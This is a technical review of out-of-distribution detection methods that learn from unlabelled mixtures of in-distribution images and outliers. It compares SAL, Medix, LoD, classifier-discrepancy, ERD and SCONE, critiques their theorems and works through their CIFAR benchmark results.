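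Du and colleagues' measurements suggest that M is well above 1. They report a ζ of 4.18 when the wild data contains only outliers. For two average gradients to be that far apart, some individual gradients must have a length of at least 2.09, and the paper's formula then gives an M of at least 8.7.

### Which conditions did the authors check?

Du and colleagues tested the condition in Theorem 2 with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and Textures as the outliers. They left out the term containing R, reasoning that the optimal risk of a large network can be close to zero. The table shows the values from Du's thesis, with an added row that scales the value at π = 1 by the mixing fraction.

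| π | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported ζ | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.43 | 2.49 | 3.16 | 3.86 | 4.18 |
| Required, without R | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| 4.18 × π | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 2.09 | 2.93 | 3.76 | 4.18 |

The reported values pass easily, but they are inconsistent with the definition. For a given network, the gap between the average wild and ID gradients is π times the gap between the average OOD and ID gradients, so it should shrink to zero as π does. The reported values instead fall along a line that reaches about 0.7 at π = 0, possibly because the network was fitted to the labelled ID images but not to the ID images in the wild data. The two groups would then have different gradients even without outliers. The scaled values still pass at π = 0.1, but not at 0.05.

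The missing term could also change the result. R is the best achievable loss on new images, not the loss on training images, and SAL's classifier mislabels about a quarter of the CIFAR-100 test images. A better network might exist, but the experiment doesn't show that its loss would be close to zero. If B were 1 and R were 0.05, the condition at π = 0.1 would require a ζ of 1.59, more than the reported 1.09.

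Other conditions are harder to meet. The discrepancy has to hold for all weights that classify ID images well, but an experiment can measure it only for particular trained networks. Du and colleagues note that smoothness holds for networks with smooth activation functions. Wide ResNets, however, normally use ReLU, which has a kink at zero. The theory also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee for a deep network.

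Sample size is probably the largest obstacle to applying the theorems to these experiments. Wide ResNet-40-2 has about 2.2 million weights (d), and the experiments use 25,000 labelled images (n). The factor √(d/n) in the sampling error is therefore about 9, while an error rate can't exceed 1. The theorems help explain why gradients might separate the two groups, but only experiments can establish SAL's accuracy on real images.

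### How pure is the selection?

Du and colleagues counted the filter's errors on mixtures they had made. With CIFAR-100 and Textures at π = 0.1, the filter wrongly keeps 3.7 percent of the wild ID images as candidate outliers and misses 30 percent of the actual outliers. Of 10,000 wild images, it therefore keeps 333 of the 9,000 ID images and 700 of the 1,000 outliers, so 68 percent of the candidates are outliers.

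The table repeats this calculation for other mixing fractions. The last column gives the FPR95 of the trained detector.

| π | ID images kept | Outliers missed | Candidates per 10,000 | Share that are outliers | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.1% | 37% | 610 | 52% | 5.77% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 30% | 1,033 | 68% | 5.73% |
| 0.2 | 4.5% | 22% | 1,920 | 81% | 5.71% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 20% | 4,235 | 94% | 5.64% |
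| 0.9 | 4.8% | 26% | 6,708 | 99% | 5.88% |

The filter is a large improvement on the raw mixture, raising the share of outliers from 5 to 52 percent in the first row. It is also far from perfect. The share of ID images kept is always close to 5 percent, which a cut-off set at 95 percent of labelled ID images would produce without any theorem. (The paper also gives a rate of 4.8 percent at π = 1, where the wild data contains no ID images, so that figure must come from another ID sample.)

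A much smaller share of the selected points were ID in a two-dimensional simulation with three clusters of ID points. Du and colleagues report 8.4 percent when the outliers formed a ring around the clusters and 6.4 percent when they formed a single distant group. On CIFAR-10 with Textures at π = 0.1, the filter selects 1.8 percent of ID images and misses 17 percent of outliers, so about 84 percent of the selected images are outliers. The classifier's predicted labels are more often correct on CIFAR-10, so the gradients of ID images tend to be shorter.

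### Why do the filter's errors do so little harm?

FPR95 on Textures varies by only 0.24 percentage points as the purity of the candidate outliers rises from 52 to 99 percent. This is smaller than the margin of 0.34 that Du and colleagues report over ten runs at π = 0.1.

The metric may be part of the explanation. The ID images among the candidates are the few percent with unusually high scores. Similar images make up only about 5 percent of the labelled set, but a third of the candidates at π = 0.1 and nearly half at π = 0.05, so training encourages the detector to reject them. This raises FPR95 very little, because FPR95 is measured at a threshold that rejects 5 percent of ID images anyway.

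If this explanation is right, the harm should appear in a metric that covers other thresholds. It appears in AUROC on Textures, which rises from 97.12 percent at π = 0.05 to 98.65 at 0.1 and 99.53 at 0.9, while FPR95 stays the same. Contamination could therefore do more harm than the FPR95 figures suggest when an operator wants to accept 99 percent of ID images.

At π = 0.1, the filter misses 30 percent of the Textures outliers, but the trained detector accepts only 5.73 percent of new ones. A classifier with unlimited flexibility that fitted the two training sets perfectly would accept every kind of image that scores below the cut-off, because no candidate outlier scores that low. The real network must be generalising from the outliers it was trained on to similar ones that the filter missed. This is plausible for images from one collection, which share many visual features, but the theorems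 don't predict how well it will work.

Textures is also small. Seventy percent of its 5,640 images is 3,948, but a mixture with 25,000 ID images needs 6,250 outliers at π = 0.2. Mixtures with this fraction of outliers or more must therefore repeat outliers or include fewer ID images, which may be another reason why the error doesn't fall. On Places365, which has far more images, FPR95 falls from 6.21 percent at π = 0.05 to 3.53 at 0.1, 2.80 at 0.2 and 1.27 at 0.5, before rising to 2.79 at 0.9.

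### Results with seen outliers

Du and colleagues followed the set-up of the WOODS experiments at π = 0.1, again with a separate detector for each outlier source, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Outlier source | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | FPR95, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| LSUN-Resize | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| LSUN-Crop | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Textures | 5.73 | 0.90 |
| Places365 | 3.53 | 2.57 |
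| **Average** | **1.88** | **0.71** |

On CIFAR-100, SAL's false positive rate averages 1.88 percent, compared with 7.80 percent for WOODS-alt. Almost nine tenths of the improvement comes from Places365, where the rate falls from 29.58 to 3.53 percent. The gain on Textures is smaller, and both methods are close to zero on SVHN and the two LSUN sets.

SAL's average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 over the five sources is 2.79 percent at π = 0.05, 1.40 percent at 0.5 and 1.75 percent at 0.9. SAL also works with other networks, although less consistently. At π = 0.1, its average FPR95 is 1.61 percent with ResNet-34 and 5.13 percent with ResNet-18.

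SAL classifies ID data less accurately than networks trained only to classify, with 73.71 percent accuracy against 75.96 on CIFAR-100, and 93.65 against 94.84 on CIFAR-10. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the labelled set, because those networks were trained on all 50,000 images. That can't be the whole reason, since WOODS-alt reached 75.22 percent on CIFAR-100 with 25,000. The heavy weight on SAL's detection loss, with no limit on the classification loss, may also contribute.

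### Which parts of SAL matter?

Du and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, using CIFAR-100 and π = 0.1. The table gives the average FPR95 over the five sources.

| Version | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| SAL | 1.88 |
| One v for all classes | 1.73 |
| Wild images below the cut-off added to the ID training set | 1.72 |
| GradNorm as the filter score | 23.84 |
| Filter score used directly, without the second stage | 33.58 |
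| Random labels in the filter | 57.39 |

A single v for all classes works about as well as one per class, even though the per-class version estimates each direction from only a few hundred images. Treating the wild images below the cut-off as extra ID data also has little effect on the average, although those images include the outliers the filter missed. FPR95 falls from 5.73 to 4.71 percent on Textures but rises from 0.07 to 1.23 percent on SVHN.

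The quality of the filter matters much more. *GradNorm*, an earlier detection score, measures the full length of a gradient computed by comparing the prediction with a uniform distribution instead of the predicted label. With GradNorm as its filter, SAL does well on SVHN (1.08 percent) but poorly on Textures (50.39) and Places365 (62.07). The average is worse than the 18.89 percent that OE achieved on the same kind of mixture without a filter, so the second stage can't compensate for a bad selection.

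The comparison doesn't show how much of SAL's advantage comes from the singular vector, because GradNorm uses the full length of the gradient and also a different target for the loss. Filtering by the full length of SAL's own gradients would separate the two effects.

Using more singular vectors doesn't improve detection. When Du and colleagues averaged the squared projections over several directions, with Textures as the outliers, FPR95 rose steadily from 5.73 percent with one vector to 6.28 percent with two and 7.78 percent with six. The average weights all directions equally, so the weaker, less informative ones may dilute a good score. A weighted combination might do better and might also catch outliers like the third one in the example.

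The filter score can also serve as a detector without the second stage. Its average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 is 16.89 percent, compared with 0.71 percent for the full method. Du and colleagues note that the score alone still beats most ID-only methods, but it has an advantage over them because finding v requires a set of images that includes outliers. The classifier in this test also has the same ID accuracy as the networks trained on all 50,000 images, which suggests that it may be better than the one SAL normally uses for filtering. Even so, the second stage removes more than nine tenths of the remaining errors on both ID datasets.

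## What other ways of separating the mixture have been tried?

SAL's filter finds outliers whose gradients lie along one line. Other methods look for outliers by how they shift the median gradient, how quickly a network learns a label for them, or how much several classifiers disagree about them. The operator doesn't have to supply π for most of these methods, but several have a setting whose best value depends on it.

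### Medix: outliers that shift the median

*A Median Perspective on Unlabeled Data for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Abbas, Falahati et al., 2025) keeps SAL's gradients and second stage but changes the filter. Its method, Medix, summarises the wild gradients by their *element-wise median*, the median taken separately for each network weight. A few extreme values hardly move a median. For example, if five ID images have gradients of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 for one weight, and two outliers have gradients of 3 and 5, the mean of all seven is 1.14 but the median is 0.1.

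The filter works as follows:

1. Compute the reference gradient and a gradient for each wild image, as SAL does.
2. Take the element-wise median of the wild gradients and measure its distance from the reference gradient.
3. For each wild image, calculate how much this distance would shrink if that image alone were removed.
4. Remove the k images with the largest reductions and add them to the candidate outliers.
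5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the distance changes by less than a tolerance ε, or until a maximum number of rounds.

If the reference gradient is 0 in the example, removing the outlier at 5 lowers the median from 0.1 to 0.05, and so does removing the outlier at 3 or the ID image at 0.2 instead. A median depends on how many values lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are, so a single weight can't distinguish a huge gradient from a slightly high one. The filter has to combine many weights, and it works if outliers fall on the harmful side of the median more often than ID images do.

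This assumption fails when outlier gradients are spread evenly around the ID average. If the two outliers had gradients of −4 and 4, the median would be 0, and removing either outlier would move the median away from the reference. SAL can detect such a pair because it squares the projections.

The number of images removed per round, k, also matters. Abbas and colleagues tried values between 4,000 and 20,000 and tuned k and ε together to maximise OOD performance, tuning that requires known outliers. With 25,000 ID images in the wild data and π = 0.01, there would be about 250 outliers, so even the smallest k would remove at least 3,700 ID images in the first round. Medix doesn't take π as an input, but a good choice of k depends on the number of outliers.

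### What the Medix bounds guarantee

The paper's two theorems concern an ideal filter that keeps exactly as many wild images as there are ID images among them. From all subsets of that size, it picks the one whose median gradient is closest to the reference. With m wild images and probability at least 1 − δ,

- share of ID images flagged ≤ π/(1 − π) + [2/(1 − π)²] · √[log(2/δ)/(2m)]
- share of outliers missed ≤ (1 − π)/(2π) + separation term + sampling error

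The second bound applies when π is at most one half. Its separation term shrinks as the average OOD gradient moves further from the reference. (An earlier version of the paper had a first term half as large in the bound on ID images.)

Neither bound guarantees better results than chance. A filter that removed the right number of images at random would, on average, flag a share π of the ID images and miss a share 1 − π of the outliers. At π = 0.1, it would flag 10 percent of ID images and miss 90 percent of outliers, while the main terms of the bounds are 11 and 450 percent. At π = 0.5, both rates would be 50 percent, while the main terms are 100 and 50 percent.

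The first bound is so weak because its proof relies only on the subset's fixed size. Every ID image wrongly removed leaves room for one outlier, so the filter can't remove more ID images than there are outliers, whatever the gradients are. The ideal filter also has to be given the number of ID images. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't cover the step-by-step algorithm they use, so the case for Medix depends on its experiments.

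### How well Medix works

Abbas and colleagues tested Medix in the WOODS set-up with π = 0.5 and averaged five runs. Medix had an average FPR95 of 0.80 percent on CIFAR-10 and 5.42 percent on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.40 and 6.74 percent for WOODS. They didn't compare it with SAL, whose published error on CIFAR-100 at the same π is much lower. Most of Medix's error on CIFAR-100 comes from Places365, where its FPR95 is 15.99 percent.

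One test of whether the filter matters replaced the median filter with one that flags wild images with a low maximum softmax probability, and kept the second stage. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, this raised FPR95 from 0.16 to 35.43 percent on SVHN and from 8.02 to 55.54 percent on Textures. The median filter is clearly better than the confidence filter, but this test can't show whether the median is better than SAL's singular vector, which uses the same gradients.

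A two-dimensional simulation raises doubts about the filter's accuracy. Medix has an error rate of 12.5 percent, even though the outliers form a single group more than 35 standard deviations from the nearest ID cluster. The paper describes this rate in one place as the share of selected points that are ID and in another as the share of outliers missed. In a similar simulation, 6.4 percent of the points that SAL selected were ID.

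Medix is not very sensitive to its settings on an easy source. With CIFAR-100 and SVHN, halving k from 20,000 to 10,000 raised FPR95 from 0.16 to 0.68 percent, and reducing ε tenfold raised it to 0.20 percent. A larger network, ResNet-50, helped on harder sources, where FPR95 was 1.36 percent on Textures and 4.13 percent on Places365.

Filtering about 15,000 wild images took 75 minutes with CIFAR-10 and 91 minutes with CIFAR-100 on one high-end graphics processor. If the program recomputes the median after removing each image in turn, the amount of computation per round grows with the square of the number of images. Sorting the gradients once per weight would avoid most of this work, because removing one value can move the median only to a neighbouring position.

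### LoD: a label that fits only the outliers

*LoD* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates the mixture by the training loss instead of the gradient. Its method, loss-difference OOD detection, adds one class to a K-class classifier and labels every wild image with it. This label is reasonable for the outliers but wrong for the wild ID images. For example, a wild photograph of a dog gets the extra label, while the labelled set contains many similar photographs labelled "dog". The extra label should therefore be harder to fit for ID images than for outliers.

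The filter has three steps:

1. Train the classifier with K + 1 classes on the labelled and wild images for 100 epochs, and record the loss of every wild image in each epoch.
2. Average each image's losses over the epochs.
3. Divide these averages into two groups with *K-means*, a method that places each value with the nearer of two group averages. The group with the lower loss supplies the candidate outliers.

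The second stage is the same as SAL's. K-means replaces the cut-off that SAL takes from the labelled ID data.

A short calculation connects LoD to the likelihood ratio of Blanchard and colleagues. Suppose the network could learn any function and gave equal weight to the labelled and wild sets. The probability it assigned to the extra class would be p_wild(x)/[p_in(x) + p_wild(x)], and the loss of a wild image would be

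log[1 + p_in(x)/p_wild(x)]

The loss falls as the mixture ratio p_wild(x)/p_in(x) rises, so it ranks images in the same order as the best possible detector. The table gives the loss for three kinds of image.

| Image | Loss at π = 0.1 | Loss at π = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| ID image that the OOD distribution never produces | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Five times as likely under OOD as under ID | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| A thousand times as likely under OOD as under ID | 0.01 | 0.09 |

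The losses follow the same pattern as the mixture ratio: at π = 0.01, only the obvious outliers still stand out.

This calculation leaves out memorisation. A large network can eventually learn wrong labels, and the losses of the wild ID images would then fall towards zero. LoD relies on *early learning*, the tendency of networks to fit correct labels before wrong ones. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier and two bell-shaped classes, in which the average loss is higher for wrongly labelled images. Their proof assumes that fewer than half of the labels are wrong and that both classes have the same share of wrong labels. LoD's batches contain three labelled images for every wild one, so at π = 0.1 only about 22 percent of all labels are wrong. But 90 percent of the extra class's labels are wrong, so the classes don't have equal shares. A gap between the average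 losses also doesn't guarantee that K-means can separate the individual images.

### When K-means splits the wrong group

K-means removes the need to choose a threshold, but it always splits the wild data into two groups, even if the data contains no outliers. It can also fail when outliers are rare, because it minimizes the total spread within the groups, and splitting a large group can reduce that spread more than isolating a small one.

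Suppose the average losses of the ID images follow a bell curve, and every outlier's loss is five standard deviations below the centre. At π = 0.1, K-means flags all the outliers and about 1 percent of the ID images. At π = 0.01, it splits the bell curve near the middle and flags about 45 percent of the ID images. The candidates from 10,000 wild images would then be 100 outliers and about 4,400 ID images. Geng and colleagues tested LoD only at π = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so their results don't cover π = 0.01.

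### LoD's results on the standard datasets

Geng and colleagues used the same set-up as WOODS and SAL. At π = 0.1, LoD's average FPR95 was 1.63 percent on CIFAR-100 and 0.48 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.88 and 0.71 percent for SAL. These differences are small, and the paper gives no margins. At π = 0.5, Medix can be compared with the other methods because both papers report the same averages for OE and WOODS.

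| Method (CIFAR-100, π = 0.5) | Places365 | Textures | Average FPR95 over five sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 40.21 | 22.86 | 14.26 |
| WOODS | 21.87 | 9.95 | 6.74 |
| Medix | 15.99 | 8.02 | 5.42 |
| SAL | **1.27** | 5.64 | 1.40 |
| LoD | 1.53 | **3.72** | **1.05** |

LoD has an FPR95 of zero on the other three sources. Its ID accuracy of 74.32 percent is slightly above SAL's 73.77.

The ratio of labelled to wild images in a batch affects the result. The table shows the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 at different ratios.

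| Labelled : wild | Places365 | Textures | ID accuracy (Places365 run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 6 | 10.50 | 8.88 | 72.90 |
| 1 : 1 | 4.08 | 6.17 | 73.06 |
| 3 : 1 | **3.34** | 4.79 | 72.21 |
| 6 : 1 | 3.91 | **3.63** | 71.38 |

Geng and colleagues argue that a higher ratio of labelled to wild images lets the correctly labelled images dominate training. This doesn't match their printed loss, which averages the two sets separately and so weights them equally at any ratio. The argument does hold if the program averages over the whole batch. At 3 : 1, averaging that way would raise the ideal loss of a wild ID image from 0.75 to 1.47 while leaving the loss of clear outliers near zero. The measurements support a higher ratio up to a point, but the error on Places365 rises again at 6 : 1.

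Longer training did not cause the memorisation that could defeat the filter. As training increased from 100 to 500 epochs, FPR95 on Textures fell from 4.79 to 3.60 percent, and in-distribution accuracy fell from 73.30 to 72.28 percent.

### Outliers from the same dataset

The standard sources leave little room for improvement, so Geng and colleagues also built harder tests. One uses six CIFAR-10 classes as ID and the other four as outliers. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 use four CIFAR-10 classes as ID and 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. The TinyImageNet test has 20 ID classes and 180 outlier classes. They ran the published code for the earlier methods and averaged the results over five random choices of classes. The table gives FPR95 at π = 0.1.

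| Test | OE | WOODS | SAL | LoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30.83 | 32.33 | 12.95 | **2.56** |
| CIFAR+10 | 11.40 | 22.39 | 4.76 | **1.50** |
| CIFAR+50 | 22.21 | 22.12 | 10.66 | **1.96** |
| TinyImageNet | 82.30 | 74.60 | 48.35 | **47.61** |

LoD's advantage over SAL is much larger here than on the standard sources, except on TinyImageNet, where both accept nearly half of the outliers.

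SAL's error on the CIFAR-10 test hardly changes with π. It is 12.95 percent at both π = 0.1 and π = 0.9, while OE's error falls from 30.83 to 6.40 percent. When nine tenths of the wild images are outliers, treating every wild image as an outlier works better than SAL's selection. This is probably because SAL's filter misses near-OOD images that the classifier labels confidently, however many outliers the wild data contains. LoD may avoid this problem because it trains on the outliers before selecting images.

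### Maximum classifier discrepancy

A different approach is to train classifiers that agree on ID images but disagree on outliers. Yu and Aizawa (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy*, use one network with two output layers, or heads, which start from different random weights. They first train both heads on the labelled images. They then fine-tune the network for 10 epochs with the usual classification loss plus

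max(1.2 − average of [H(p₁) − H(p₂)] over unlabelled images, 0)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the softmax probabilities of the two heads, and H is the entropy, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and log K when all K classes are equally likely. The term raises the first head's entropy and lowers the second's on the unlabelled images. Training on labelled images counteracts this for ID inputs, so the disagreement between the heads should grow mainly on outliers. At test time, the score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two heads' probabilities.

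In the main experiments, Yu and Aizawa use the test images themselves as the unlabelled training images. They also set aside 1,000 images from each dataset, labelled as ID or OOD, to tune the method and decide when to stop training. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and DenseNet as the network, FPR95 was between 0.2 and 1.9 percent on five sources of outliers. These figures measure how well the method sorts images it has already trained on, after tuning with some labelled outliers.

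Training on the test images is not essential. Yu and Aizawa also trained on part of the test data and then tested on all 9,000 ID images and 9,000 outliers, which were cropped TinyImageNet images. Most of these 18,000 images could be new to the network. The table shows the results with 9,000 ID images in the unlabelled set. Discrepancy is the average of H(p₁) − H(p₂), and detection error weights both kinds of error equally.

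| Outliers in training | Discrepancy, ID | Discrepancy, outliers | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.05 | 3.08 | 0.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.62 | 4.03 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 3.93 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 1.08 | 3.40 | 3.8% |

The discrepancy on ID images grows when outliers are rare because the margin is fixed at 1.2. With 100 classes, the discrepancy of an image can't exceed log 100 (4.61), so outliers alone can raise the average to 1.2 only if they make up at least 26 percent of the unlabelled data. Below that share, the loss can reach zero only if the heads also disagree about ID images. In the last row, the weighted average of the two discrepancies is 1.20, equal to the margin. The right margin therefore depends on π, even though the method doesn't take π as an input.

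Fine-tuning also reduced classification accuracy by 5 percent. Yu and Aizawa suggest keeping the original classifier for the known classes, which requires running a second network.

### Ensembles that disagree only on outliers

Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, combine disagreement with the early learning that LoD uses. Their method, ERD, starts with several copies of a trained classifier. They label the whole unlabelled set with a different known class for each copy, such as "truck" for one and "frog" for another. They then fine-tune each copy on these images together with the correctly labelled set, and stop when accuracy on held-out ID images is highest.

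Training has to stop early. The copies learn their assigned labels for the outliers first, because nothing in the labelled set contradicts those labels. With more training, they would also learn to label dogs in the wild data "truck" or "frog", and would disagree about ID images. In one experiment on house numbers, with the digits 0 to 4 as ID and the rest as outliers, held-out accuracy began to fall after seven epochs.

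The score is half the sum of the absolute differences between two copies' probabilities, averaged over all pairs of copies. If two copies give an outlier the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the score is 0.7. If they give an ID image (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) and (0.03, 0.94, 0.03), the score is 0.04.

Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a two-layer network when the data form clusters of similar size and only a limited share of each cluster has wrong labels. The second condition was easy to meet in their experiments. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as outliers, there were about 40,000 labelled images and 5,000 unlabelled ID images, so correct labels outnumbered wrong ones by about eight to one. In the WOODS set-up, the labelled and wild ID images are equally numerous. Half the images in most classes would then have the wrong label, so early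 stopping could no longer rely on a large majority of correct labels.

The hardest tests treat half of a dataset's classes as ID and the other half as OOD. Half of the unlabelled images are outliers, and the test images are new ones from the same classes. Țifrea and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so they report the share of ID images accepted when the detector catches 95 percent of outliers. This share can't be converted into the FPR95 used for WOODS. Each cell below gives AUROC and then this share, both in percent.

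| Method | CIFAR-10 halves | CIFAR-100 halves |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble trained on ID data only | 80 / 39 | 78 / 35 |
| Maximum classifier discrepancy | 69 / 25 | 70 / 26 |
| nnPU, given the true π | 61 / 11 | 53 / 6 |
| Classifier for ID against mixture | 85 / 43 | 66 / 13 |
| ERD, three copies | **89 / 57** | **81 / 41** |

nnPU is a positive-unlabelled method for neural networks. It does badly here even though it receives the true mixing fraction. Maximum classifier discrepancy also does worse than an ensemble that never sees the unlabelled data, despite its near-perfect results on easier outliers. Unlabelled data can therefore make near-OOD detection worse if the training method uses it poorly.

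The fourth row shows the approach of Blanchard and colleagues, using a neural network with early stopping. Its AUROC was 100 percent on all three tests with outliers from a different dataset, slightly better than ERD on one of them. This suggests that a simple classifier can be enough for obvious outliers, and that ERD's added complexity matters mainly for subtler ones.

ERD's result on CIFAR-10 is far below the 99.4 percent AUROC that Geng and colleagues report for LoD on their own division of the dataset. The number of ID classes, the wild sets and the networks all differ, so the gap doesn't measure the difference between the methods.

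ERD can train on the test images but doesn't have to. It needs a batch of unlabelled images and about five minutes of fine-tuning on two graphics processors, so Țifrea and colleagues recommend it for periodic checks rather than immediate decisions. Their example is a hospital that searches each week's X-rays for a new disease. On a collection of medical image tests, ERD raised the average AUROC from 85 percent for the best earlier method to 91 percent. Țifrea and colleagues warn that ERD isn't suited to very rare outliers, since the unlabelled set must contain at least a few examples of the new classes.

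### STEP and TSL

Two other methods come from semi-supervised learning. Zhou and colleagues proposed STEP in 2021 for problems where labelled ID data is also limited. In 2023, He and colleagues proposed TSL (topological structure learning). Abbas and colleagues count both among the methods that learn from unlabelled wild data, but object that neither has a clear mechanism for identifying the outliers in it.

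Geng and colleagues compared STEP and TSL with SAL and LoD on CIFAR-100. They made two versions of TinyImageNet, one cropped and one resized, then put one version in the wild data and tested on the other, so that no method could rely on having trained on the test inputs. In tests on the resized images, FPR95 was 72.31 percent for STEP, 57.52 for TSL, 43.11 for SAL and 23.54 for LoD. The order was the same on the cropped images, with 48.68 percent for STEP and 29.48 for TSL. This is a single comparison by the developers of a competing method, and they didn't test STEP with the small labelled sets it was designed for.

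### The methods side by side

| Method | Signal from the unlabelled data | Need to know π | Extra training cost | Main failure case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medix | How removing an image moves the median gradient | Not as an input, but a good k depends on it | More than an hour to filter 15,000 images, then detector training | Rare outliers, or outlier gradients on both sides of the ID average |
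| LoD | How well an extra class label fits each image | No | One 100-epoch run to filter, then detector training | Few or no outliers, so that K-means splits the ID images |
| Maximum classifier discrepancy | Disagreement between two heads | Not as an input, but a good margin depends on it | 10 epochs of fine-tuning | Near-OOD inputs, and rare outliers |
| ERD | Disagreement between copies trained on different false labels | No | Fine-tuning of two or three networks for each new batch | Too few outliers, or too many wild ID images relative to labelled ones |

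## What if some unusual-looking images should still be accepted?

A detector trained to accept as few wild images as possible tends to reject both outliers and shifted images. Shifted images, such as a blurred photograph of a dog, show known classes under new conditions.

### What training does to shifted images

Bai and colleagues tested this with a mixture of 40 percent CIFAR-10 images, 50 percent CIFAR-10 images with random noise added (π_c = 0.5), and 10 percent outliers (π_s = 0.1). Out of 10,000 wild images, an ideal detector with 95 percent recall on clean and noisy images would reject 1,450. A detector that also rejected every noisy image would reject 6,200, and it is the better of the two by WOODS's objective.

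WOODS rejected 58.49 percent of a held-out wild sample when house numbers were the outliers. If it rejected all the house numbers and 5 percent of the clean images, it must have rejected about 93 percent of the noisy ones.

Training also degrades the classifier's predictions on noisy images. The small change to the logits that raises an image's energy fastest lowers each logit in proportion to its softmax probability. For the logits 6, 2 and 1, the first falls about 55 times as fast as the second, so the prediction becomes flatter. Lowering all the logits equally would preserve the prediction, but WOODS constrains classification only on labelled images, none of which are noisy.

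A network trained only for classification labelled 75.05 percent of the noisy images correctly. Accuracy was 52.76 percent with WOODS and 37.61 percent with OE, which flattens the predictions directly. Yet WOODS had an FPR95 of only 2.11 percent, because FPR95 counts only the house-number images that are accepted and so does not reflect how many images of dogs are rejected.

### SCONE's energy margin

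SCONE, which Bai and colleagues presented at ICML in 2023, differs from WOODS only in requiring labelled images to have energy below a negative margin η instead of below zero. The loss for a labelled image becomes σ(w · (E(x) − η)), and the loss for a wild image stays the same.

Setting η to zero gives WOODS. With w = 1, changing η from 0 to −10 raises the loss on a labelled image with an energy of −6.02 from 0.002 to 0.98, so the network's logits have to rise much further.

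Shifted images are more likely to be accepted if the network gives them similar features to labelled images of the same class, because raising the logits of one group then raises those of the other. The shape of the sigmoid also helps, because it leaves almost no pressure to reject a noisy image once its energy is very low. With w = 1, the slope of the loss on wild images is 0.25 at zero energy but only about 0.00005 at −10.

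Bai and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes. Let f be the difference between the two logits, and fix the logits themselves at f/2 and −f/2. Suppose that every labelled image is correctly classified and has energy below η. Then |f| must exceed −2η − 2 log 2. Suppose also that every shifted image lies within a distance δ of an ID image of the same class, and that f changes by at most L per unit of distance. Moving to the shifted image changes f by at most Lδ, so the label stays correct and the detector accepts the image if

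η < −log 2 − Lδ/2

For example, if Lδ is 4, η must be below −2.69. A margin η of −3 keeps |f| above 4.61 for the ID images and above 0.61 for the shifted ones.

The proposition explains the idea but doesn't guarantee that a stricter margin will help a real network. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes a margin easier to meet, but it also multiplies L by ten. A network with free logits can also lower its energy by adding the same constant to each one, which doesn't move any image further from the boundary between classes. The margin can also help outliers that lie close to ID images, just as it helps shifted images.

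### Accuracy gained and outliers accepted

The table shows the effect of the margin with house numbers as the outliers. All figures are percentages.

| Margin η | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 | Wild images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.76 | 2.11 | 58.49 |
| −2 | 58.47 | 3.19 | 55.54 |
| −10 | 84.69 | 10.86 | 17.30 |
| −20 | 84.57 | 19.04 | 16.23 |

Bai and colleagues use the last column to choose η without labels. They look for the margin at which the share of rejected images suddenly drops, since this suggests that the detector has started to accept shifted images. The drop is easy to see here because half the stream is noisy. If only 2 percent of the stream were noisy, the drop could be at most about two percentage points, and accepting more real outliers could cause a similar drop.

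The next table gives accuracy on noisy images, then FPR95, for each outlier source at π_c = 0.5 and π_s = 0.1. (Some captions in the paper swap these two fractions, but the text and the other tables agree on this order.)

| Outliers | OE | WOODS | SCONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 37.61 / 0.84 | 52.76 / 2.11 | 84.69 / 10.86 |
| LSUN-Crop | 41.37 / 3.07 | 76.90 / 1.80 | 84.58 / 10.23 |
| LSUN-Resize | 46.89 / 0.70 | 78.75 / 0.60 | 80.31 / 0.87 |
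| Textures | 44.71 / 29.36 | 83.14 / 39.10 | 85.56 / 37.15 |
| Places365 | 35.98 / 27.02 | 54.58 / 30.48 | 85.21 / 37.56 |
| **Average** | 41.31 / 12.20 | 69.23 / 14.82 | 84.07 / 19.33 |

SCONE has the highest accuracy on noisy images with every source, but also the highest average FPR95. Noisy images in the stream seem to make WOODS a worse detector too. Its FPR95 on Textures is 39.10 percent here, compared with 5.95 percent in the original experiments, which had the same share of outliers but no noisy images.

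The accuracy figures count every correct label, even for images the detector would reject. Bai and colleagues don't report how many noisy images pass the threshold used for FPR95, so we don't know what share of them a deployed system would both accept and label correctly.

As the share of noisy images in the wild data (π_c) rises from 0.1 to 0.9, SCONE's accuracy rises from 78.27 to 86.18 percent, while WOODS's falls from 73.65 to 52.84 percent. The proposition doesn't predict SCONE's rise, because its guarantee depends only on labelled images. One possible cause is batch normalisation, which rescales features using the averages of each training batch and may adapt to the noise.

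The margin's value depends on the kind of shift. Bai and colleagues tested 19 kinds, with house numbers as the outliers. For frosted-glass blur, SCONE raised accuracy from 38.22 to 69.32 percent. For eight others, including fog and defocus blur, it changed accuracy by less than one point. With defocus blur, SCONE had an accuracy of 94.86 percent, compared with 94.76 for WOODS, but its FPR95 was 11.19 percent, compared with 0.88.

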